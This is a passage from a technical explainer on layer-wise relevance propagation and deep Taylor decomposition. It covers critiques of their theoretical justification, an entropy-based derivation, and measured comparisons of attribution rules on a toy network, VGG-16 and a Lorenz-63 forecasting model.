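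Under both rules, an input of zero can receive relevance, so the map is no longer the input times a modified gradient. But the rules avoid the problem caused by shifting the zero point of the inputs. The w² shares do not depend on the inputs, and the zᴮ shares depend on them only through their distances from the bounds, which stay the same if the bounds shift with the data.

Montavon and colleagues tested the w² and zᴮ rules on a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLUs, which had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The network's output was the sum of its hidden activations, so each hidden neuron's relevance equalled its activation, as the derivation assumes. Both rules put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Both produced blurred maps, which aligned well with the image under the zᴮ rule but imperfectly under the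 w² rule. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the empty border.

### Extending the derivation to deep networks

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance generally differs from its activation. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that R_k = a_k c_k, where c_k is positive and stays constant when the activations below change. R_k then equals the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are scaled by c_k, and c_k cancels from the shares. To repeat the step one layer down, c_j must be nearly constant too. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is, because a_j affects c_j only through sums over many other neurons.

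In the running example, LRP-z+ gives A a relevance of 3. A's activation is also 3, so c_A = 1, and the next step treats A's relevance as x_1 + x_2. But LRP-z+ passes the entire output through D to A, so A's relevance is f(x) = −15x_1 + 9x_2 throughout the region. Raising x_1 lowers f but raises the assumed function. Expanding f around the origin gives (−15, 18), the LRP-0 map, instead of (1, 2).

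Wide layers reduce the direct effect of a_j on c_j, but c_j can still vary because it also depends on neuron j's neighbours, which change when the inputs to neuron j change. Here c_A equals 3 − 6B/A, so it changes with B even if A stays fixed.

In LRP-0, c_k is the derivative of the output with respect to a_k, which is exactly constant within a linear region. The difficulty is instead that c_k can be negative, as it is for B and E.

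### Three results about root points

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) analyses the recursion without assuming that c_k is constant. At each layer, it expands the relevance function that the layer above actually produced.

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is reliable only if the root is in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf first prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where a root may lie, because at each layer this region is inside the linear region of the network above. Deep Taylor decomposition is therefore still confined to the small regions that make a direct expansion difficult.

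The practical rules do not check this condition. In the running network, the w² root for A is (−0.5, 0.5), but E switches off on the way there, at (0.83, 1.83). Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 inputs on a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, though all of them should have. In a further check, 13.85 per cent of the roots gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain that output. One small network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but the percentages may differ for trained networks.

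A negative bias does not guarantee a valid root either. It makes a ReLU neuron output zero at the origin, but the neuron's gradient there is also zero, so the origin lies in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

The second result covers roots that stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. The relevances then take the form

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, apart from a term for the relevance at the root itself. The roots of the hidden layers drop out. With a root of zero at the input, the result is gradient × input, so the recursion adds nothing to ordinary backpropagation.

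LRP-z+ is not of this kind, because its roots depend on the layer's input. The third result shows that roots that vary with the input can produce any explanation. This is because the next expansion uses the derivatives of the relevances, which depend on how fast the root changes with the input as well as on where it is.

In the running network, the LRP-z+ root for the output is (0.5, 1) in terms of D and E. Write the root as (D̃, Ẽ), so that D has relevance 2(D − D̃) = 3 and E has relevance −(E − Ẽ) = 0. If the root is fixed, the derivatives are 2 and −1. Now let D̃ rise by 0.375 for each unit increase in D, and Ẽ by 1.5 for each unit increase in E. The relevances at the present input are unchanged, but their derivatives become 1.25 and 0.5. The gradients of D and E are (−2, 2) and (11, −5), so the combined gradient is

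1.25·(−2, 2) + 0.5·(11, −5) = (3, 0).

If the roots in the layers below are fixed and the root for the inputs is at the origin, the map is (3, 0). The map can be (0, 3) or any other pair if the roots move at other rates.

Requiring the output to stay zero at the root as the root moves would exclude this example. If all the neurons in a layer also shared one root, the scores would again be the gradient times (x − x̃). But deep Taylor decomposition lets each neuron have its own root, so this requirement alone would not guarantee that result.

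Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions. But Sixt and Landgraf show that each expansion would then add another order of derivative, up to order n in a network with n layers, and nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave.

### Whether the critique refutes the rules

In practice, deep Taylor decomposition holds c_k constant and so ignores how the roots move, but it still allows too much freedom in choosing the root. If no weight is zero, the direction v_j = t_j / w_jk produces any chosen shares t_j that add up to 1. For example, splitting B's relevance equally corresponds to the root (0.83, 2.5). Since a suitable root justifies almost any conserving rule, the derivation is not evidence for LRP-z+ over the alternatives.

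This refutes only a justification for the rules. LRP-z+ still conserves relevance and is still continuous where a single ReLU switches, because the proofs of both properties use only its shares. Sixt and Landgraf explain its insensitivity to the class by the flaws in deep Taylor decomposition, but that insensitivity follows from multiplying non-negative matrices, regardless of how they were derived.

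Sixt and Landgraf also answered a defence of LRP-z+. Arras, Osman and Samek (a co-author of the original LRP paper) had found that the rule highlighted the right objects when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes, and suggested that the loss of class information might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question left it visually unchanged. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the map can depend on the question without depending on the layers that determine the answer.

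LRP's developers did not rely on the derivation alone. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends the deep Taylor rules as a default, but if the maps are unsatisfactory, it advises trying other rules and choosing by pixel-flipping, a test that removes the most relevant pixels first. The critique does not undermine this kind of support, which is still subject to the limits of the test.

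Another response is to treat the root as an assumption about the data. Kindermans and colleagues showed in their work on noise that each deep Taylor rule corresponds to a different model of how signal and distractor combine. The root is the distractor, and the input minus the root is the signal. In the earlier example with x_1 = s + n and x_2 = n, LRP-0 puts the root at (0, 0) and so treats the whole input as signal. The correct root is (n, n), which gives x_1 all the relevance.

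PatternAttribution estimates such a root from data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that a good estimate leaves a distractor uncorrelated with the neuron's output. In the example, if s and n are independent, this criterion selects (n, n). It narrows the choice of root, but only by using training data.

### Zero relative entropy to a reference

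Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules from an optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow through the active neurons, with a message π_jk on each connection. The flow must carry the whole output and conserve relevance at every hidden neuron. Many flows satisfy these constraints, and the solution is the one whose proportions best match a reference ρ_jk taken from the forward pass.

Relative entropy measures the mismatch. For neuron k, let p_jk be the proportions of the absolute messages |π_jk|, and q_jk those of the absolute reference values |ρ_jk|. The quantity to minimise is

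Σ_k n_k Σ_j p_jk log(p_jk / q_jk),

where n_k is the sum of the absolute messages from k. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the proportions match wherever relevance flows. A separate condition makes the signs of the messages follow those of the reference, up to a common sign at each neuron. If each neuron's reference values have a non-zero sum, the unique solution is

π_jk = (ρ_jk / Σ_i ρ_ik) R_k,

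and the minimum is exactly zero. To construct this flow, start at the output and split each neuron's relevance in the reference proportions. Conservation then holds automatically, so it never conflicts with matching the reference.

Using the signed contributions a_j w_jk as the reference gives LRP-0, and using only their positive parts gives LRP-z+. Weighting the normalised positive and negative contributions separately gives LRP-αβ. The sign condition matters for LRP-0. B has a relevance of −6 and contributions of 3 and −2, so LRP-0 sends −18 and 12 to the inputs. Messages of −3.6 and −2.4 have the same absolute proportions and sum, but the sign condition rules them out. For a non-negative reference, the entropy also compares two random walks backwards through the network, but this interpretation does not extend to LRP-0.

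The result now depends on the choice of reference instead of the choice of root. Neuron A has a relevance of 3 and receives contributions of 1 and 2. If these contributions are the reference, the split (1, 2) has zero relative entropy and (1.5, 1.5) has about 0.18. If the reference is the squared weights, which are equal, (1.5, 1.5) has zero relative entropy and (1, 2) has about 0.17. The theorem also applies when the reference is the absolute contributions, which gives the deliberately poor rule that Bach and colleagues used as a warning. With v_j w_jk as the reference, it covers deep Taylor rules when all the neurons involved are active.

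Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem shows that a reference and conservation together determine a unique flow. They state that it "does not select a canonical reference, nor guarantee the faithfulness of the result". In the same paper, they derive backpropagation from a constrained optimisation problem that needs no reference, because the network's function already determines its gradient away from switching points.

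Uniqueness theorems for other attribution methods also start from a choice. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the only scores that satisfy four particular axioms. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable theorem. But computing Shapley values requires defining the network's output when some features are absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe that definition as often the most consequential choice in such methods. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report theirs.

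The entropy formulation leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the messages themselves with the contributions instead of comparing proportions at each neuron. Contributions generally do not form a conserving flow, so the minimum is usually above zero, and an iterative algorithm finds a compromise solution.

For the running network's second class, with logit D + E = 3, the positive contributions follow two routes. One runs through A and D, with total contributions of 3, 3 and 2 at its successive steps, and the other runs through B and E, with 3, 4 and 1. LRP-z+ splits the output between the routes 2 to 1, based only on the contributions at the last step. The Sinkhorn rule splits it in proportion to the geometric mean of each route's contributions over all the steps, which gives 1.60 through A and 1.40 through B. The input scores are then (1.93, 1.07), compared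 with (1.67, 1.33) under LRP-z+.

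## Measured comparisons of gradients and relevance propagation

Attempts to derive the rules have not settled which to use, so the choice has to rest partly on measurement. Every measurement compares a map with something else, such as the effect of removing an input, the outline of an object or a set of known equations. Different comparisons favour different methods, and the network in the running example is small enough to show why.

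### Removing the inputs of the running network

The simplest comparison is to set one input to zero and record how the output changes. For the example network at (1, 2), the removals described earlier give effects of −1 for x_1 and 15 for x_2. Ancona and colleagues call this Occlusion-1 and use it as their benchmark for methods that alter the input.

The two effects add up to 14 instead of 3 because each is measured with the other input present. Shapley values average each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs to a baseline, here (0, 0). If x_1 is added first, it changes the output from 0 to −12, and x_2 then raises it by 15. If x_2 is added first, it changes the output from 0 to 4, and x_1 then lowers it by 1. The averages are −6.5 for x_1 and 9.5 for x_2.

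| | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | −1 | 15 | 14 |
| Shapley value | −6.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Gradient | −15 | 9 | −6 |
| LRP-0 | −15 | 18 | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| LRP-z+ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

LRP-0 has the right signs and ranks x_2 first, as both references do, but its scores are too large because it extends the slopes at (1, 2) all the way to zero. The slopes change along the way. For example, when x_2 falls below 1, neuron D switches off and the slope drops from 9 to 5. LRP-γ also has the right signs and order. LRP-z+ has the right order but the wrong sign for x_1. The gradient ranks x_1 first, which is correct for small changes of equal size but wrong for removal.

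Which LRP rule does best depends on the criterion. All three maps and the Shapley values sum to 3, so each map differs from both Shapley values by the same amount. The difference is 5.9 for LRP-γ, 7.5 for LRP-z+ and 8.5 for LRP-0. LRP-z+ is therefore closer to the Shapley values than LRP-0, but it has a wrong sign, and LRP-0 does better on that criterion.

A γ of about 0.17 would reproduce the Shapley values exactly, but this is not evidence for the rule, because some γ was bound to match. The two inputs' scores have a fixed sum, so matching one matches both, and raising γ moves the score of x_1 continuously from −15 towards 1, so it must equal −6.5 at some γ. For the second class, with logit D + E, the Shapley values are (6.5, −3.5), and matching them requires a γ of about 0.08.

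The ranking of the rules also depends on the weights, which here produce strong cancellation and cause several ReLUs to switch on or off between x and zero. In the linear model f = x_1 − x_2 at (3, 1), removal and Shapley values both give (3, −1). LRP-0 gives the same values, while LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives (2.4, −0.4) and LRP-z+ gives (2, 0). One constructed network can't show which rule is better in general, since it is easy to construct another that reverses the result.

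Ancona and colleagues turned removal into a more general test, Sensitivity-n, which extends completeness to subsets of features. The scores of any n features should add up to the change in output when those features are removed. In the running network, the scores must be (−1, 15) for n = 1 and must sum to 3 for n = 2. Since −1 and 15 sum to 14, no map satisfies both conditions, and the test can only measure how closely a map approaches the requirement at each n.

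Their 2017 study also included maps of handwritten digits from four convolutional networks, each with a different activation function. LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for both the sigmoid and softplus networks. Softplus is a smooth approximation to the ReLU that is positive at zero.

### Finding the signal behind a distractor

Removal tests which function the network computes, not which inputs carry the signal. The linear model of Kindermans and colleagues shows that these are different questions. In the earlier example, where x_1 = s + n and x_2 = n, only the weights (1, −1) recover the signal s for every value of the distractor n, but the signal's direction is (1, 0) because x_2 contains no signal.

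The gradient equals the weight vector, (1, −1), whose second entry only cancels the distractor n. If x_2 were n/2 instead of n, the weights would have to be (1, −2), and the gradient would rank x_2 first even though x_2 still contained no signal. The LRP-0 scores are s + n and −n in both cases, so they do not isolate the signal either.

A removal test does not detect this. With s = 0.01 and n = 1, setting x_2 to zero raises the output from 0.01 to 1.01, so the effect of x_2 is −1. Because the model is linear, removal effects, Shapley values and LRP-0 scores all equal (1.01, −1). LRP-0 would therefore score perfectly in any removal test on this model but poorly in a test of whether it finds the signal.

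LRP-z+ gives (0.01, 0), which assigns the whole output to the input with the signal, but only because n is positive. With n = −1, the input is (−0.99, −1) and the contributions are −0.99 and 1, so LRP-z+ assigns the whole output to x_2. The network's weights and a single input are not enough to separate signal from distractor. PatternAttribution gets the missing information from covariances in the training data.

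### Six rules on VGG-16

In a preprint, Gibaru and Nyiri compare six rules on VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The network uses only ReLU activations and max-pooling, so LRP-0 is gradient × input. The comparison does not include the plain gradient.

They measured faithfulness on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes, using the same patch-blurring test as on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where a higher score is better. They measured localisation as the share of absolute relevance that fell inside the animal's marked outline in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. They also computed the rank correlation between the absolute maps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 more photographs.

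| Rule | Output left to biases | Negative relevance | Faithfulness | Localisation | Class correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| LRP-z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ, weights set by activation | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
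| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

All six rules conserved the output to within rounding error once the biases' shares were counted, which confirms that the programs were correct. The rules differed in how much of the output they assigned to the pixels. LRP-0 assigned an average of 92 per cent of the logit to the biases, leaving about 8 per cent for the pixels. Half of the relevance in its maps was negative, with the sign alternating from pixel to pixel.

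LRP-0 scored only slightly higher than a random map on faithfulness, while LRP-z+ scored about eight times as high. LRP-z+ and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 did not clearly differ, with a mean paired difference of 0.000 ± 0.003. The Sinkhorn rule followed edges and textures from the lower layers and was less faithful. Adding the negative contributions at a suitable scale brought it close to LRP-z+, but each image then took 93 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for LRP-z+ and 0.11 seconds for LRP-0.

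The animals covered 58 per cent of the image on average, so a random map gets a localisation score of 0.577. LRP-0 scored well above this level, so its absolute scores concentrate on the animal, even though its signed scores did poorly in the blurring test. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 localised best. A high score is evidence of a good explanation only if the network bases its decision on the animal, because a faithful map would score badly if the network relied on the background.

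Gibaru and Nyiri also divided 200 animals into head and body. Under LRP-z+, the head covered a median of 21 per cent of the image and received 51 per cent of the pixel relevance. Per unit of area it received 2.5 times as much as the body, and it received more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. They note that these shares describe the flow under the chosen rule and do not test what the hidden units cause. Testing whether the network depends more on the head would require altering the heads and observing the logit.

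LRP-0 is the only rule that did better on class correlation. The other five ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. The convergence of long non-negative products would suggest this result for the rules without negative relevance. LRP-0's value of 0.76 is still high, possibly in part because gradient × input multiplies both classes' gradients by the same pixel values, so bright and dark areas leave the same pattern in both maps. The measure also ignores signs, which differed between the running network's two classes on both inputs.

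This result comes from one convolutional network in a preprint whose researchers proposed some of the rules they tested. The large gap in faithfulness did not appear on their other network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, where LRP-0 and a corrected form of LRP-z+ both scored 0.216.

### Why patch scores favour smooth maps

Each patch in the blurring test covers 256 pixels with three colour channels, and its relevance is the sum of 768 signed scores. When the signs alternate, most of the sum cancels. For example, a four-pixel patch with scores of 50, −49, 50 and −49 has a total of 2, while a patch with four scores of 1 has a total of 4. The test would blur the second patch first, although every score in the first is far larger in magnitude.

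In a linear model this order would be right, since removing all four pixels would change the output by only 2. But VGG-16 is not linear over a change as large as blurring a patch, which switches many neurons on or off. LRP-0 uses only the slopes at the original image, and the error from extending them may be larger than the small total left after the cancellation. The low score for LRP-0 therefore shows that its map predicts the effect of blurring badly, but not that the slopes in the map are wrong.

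LRP-z+ has no such cancellation when the logit is positive. Its map is smooth, and a patch's total grows with how much of the object it covers. Gibaru and Nyiri also ran a test that replaced all but the highest-scoring pixels with black or with a blurred copy of the image. They observe that both this test and the blurring test favour maps that cover the object. An evenly filled silhouette of the object, drawn without access to the network, could do well in both.

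Patch size also affects the reference itself. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and mapped the effect on the output. The map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They also noted that, for the image classifier Inception v3, all the gradient-based maps varied more from pixel to pixel than the maps from grey squares. A comparison that uses large patches therefore puts gradients at a disadvantage, which smaller patches might reduce.

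### Stability under small noise

In the noise test described earlier, the logit changed by a median of only 0.000005, but the LRP-0 map changed by a median of 1.5 per cent and the LRP-z+ map by 0.06 per cent. The map changed by 0.073 per cent under LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) and by 0.11 per cent when the activations set the weights.

Such a test measures continuity, so a map that never changed would get a perfect result even if it had nothing to do with the network. When a gate switches, the slopes of the function change, and a correct gradient map has to change with them. The movement of LRP-0 is therefore correct if the map is meant to show local slopes, but it is a fault if users want similar inputs with similar outputs to have similar explanations.

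### A fully connected network that forecasts a known system

Photographs do not come with a correct map, but a physical system with known equations has exact derivatives. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos. It has three variables, X, Y and Z, which change over time according to

dX/dt = 10(Y − X),

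dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y,

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

A fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons was trained to use the present state to predict the state 0.25 time units later. It explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data. The algebra of masks and weight matrices applies directly to this kind of network.

The comparison uses three references computed without the network. The first, for the gradient, consists of the nine derivatives that the equations give at each of 500 states, one for each pair of future and present variables. The second, for gradient × input and LRP, multiplies each derivative by the value of its present variable. The third, for integrated gradients and Shapley values, averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline.

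The correlation between signed gradient × input and LRP-ε was 0.95. In a ReLU network the two differ only because of the stabiliser ε, which Higgs and colleagues set to a relatively large 0.1. At that setting, an output of 0.1 would lose half its relevance in the first step. The correlation pools all the states, so a loss that varies between states lowers it even when the proportions within each map stay the same.

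Gradient × input also had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with LRP-z+. Higgs and colleagues applied these two rules only in the penultimate layer and used LRP-ε in all the others. Dropping the negative contributions in that one layer therefore produced most of the difference. They advise against using LRP-z+ when the predicted quantity can increase or decrease, because opposing influences then have a physical meaning.

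The plain gradient had almost no signed correlation with gradient × input and the LRP maps, with values between −0.08 and 0.02. Taking absolute values raised the correlation to at most 0.35. The variables were standardised to a mean of zero, so multiplying by the input reverses the sign of the score whenever a variable is below its mean. Two maps can therefore be uncorrelated even when both are correct, because they measure different things.

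Each group of methods agreed best with the reference built for it. Excluding LRP-z+, the correlation between absolute scores was 0.86 to 0.99 for matching references and 0.19 to 0.33 for others. Signs distinguished matching references from others less clearly. Methods agreed with the signs of their own reference in 90 to 100 per cent of cases and with those of another attribution reference in 65 to 76 per cent.

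These results do not rank the gradient against LRP. Higgs and colleagues stress that each reference serves as ground truth only for its own group. The reference for LRP is gradient × input computed with the true derivatives instead of the network's. A poor score for LRP-z+ against this reference mainly confirms that LRP-z+ does not compute gradient × input.

A physical reference also tests the network and the explanation together. Backpropagation gives the network's derivatives exactly, so if the gradient map differs from the system's true derivatives, the network has learned the wrong derivatives. Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations agreed least with their references in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even with incorrect derivatives. They describe a similar case from weather forecasting,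 in which Tian and colleagues computed the derivatives of the neural network GraphCast. The derivatives were numerically exact, but the sensitivities to moisture were ten times as large as those in a physical model.

### Inputs that the network has never seen

Most applications have no known equations, so removal and blurring remain the usual tests. Their main weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the network's output may come from the lost information or from the unfamiliarity of the input.

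Suppose that all the running network's training data came from the wedge x_1 < x_2 < 2.2x_1, where f(x) = −15x_1 + 9x_2. Training would then never have constrained the output of −12 at (1, 0), which lies far outside the wedge. Gradient × input looks inaccurate when compared with the removal effect of 15 for x_2, but that effect depends on the output at (1, 0). Replacing x_2 = 2 by 1.5 keeps the input inside the wedge and lowers the output by 4.5. The gradient predicts this change exactly, since the slope of 9 times the change of 0.5 is 4.5.

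For physical data, Higgs and colleagues recommend changing groups of related variables together, so that the altered state could occur in reality. Temperature and pressure, for example, cannot vary independently in the atmosphere. The researchers also question stability tests in such systems, because near a tipping point a small change in the input should have a large effect, and a faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly.
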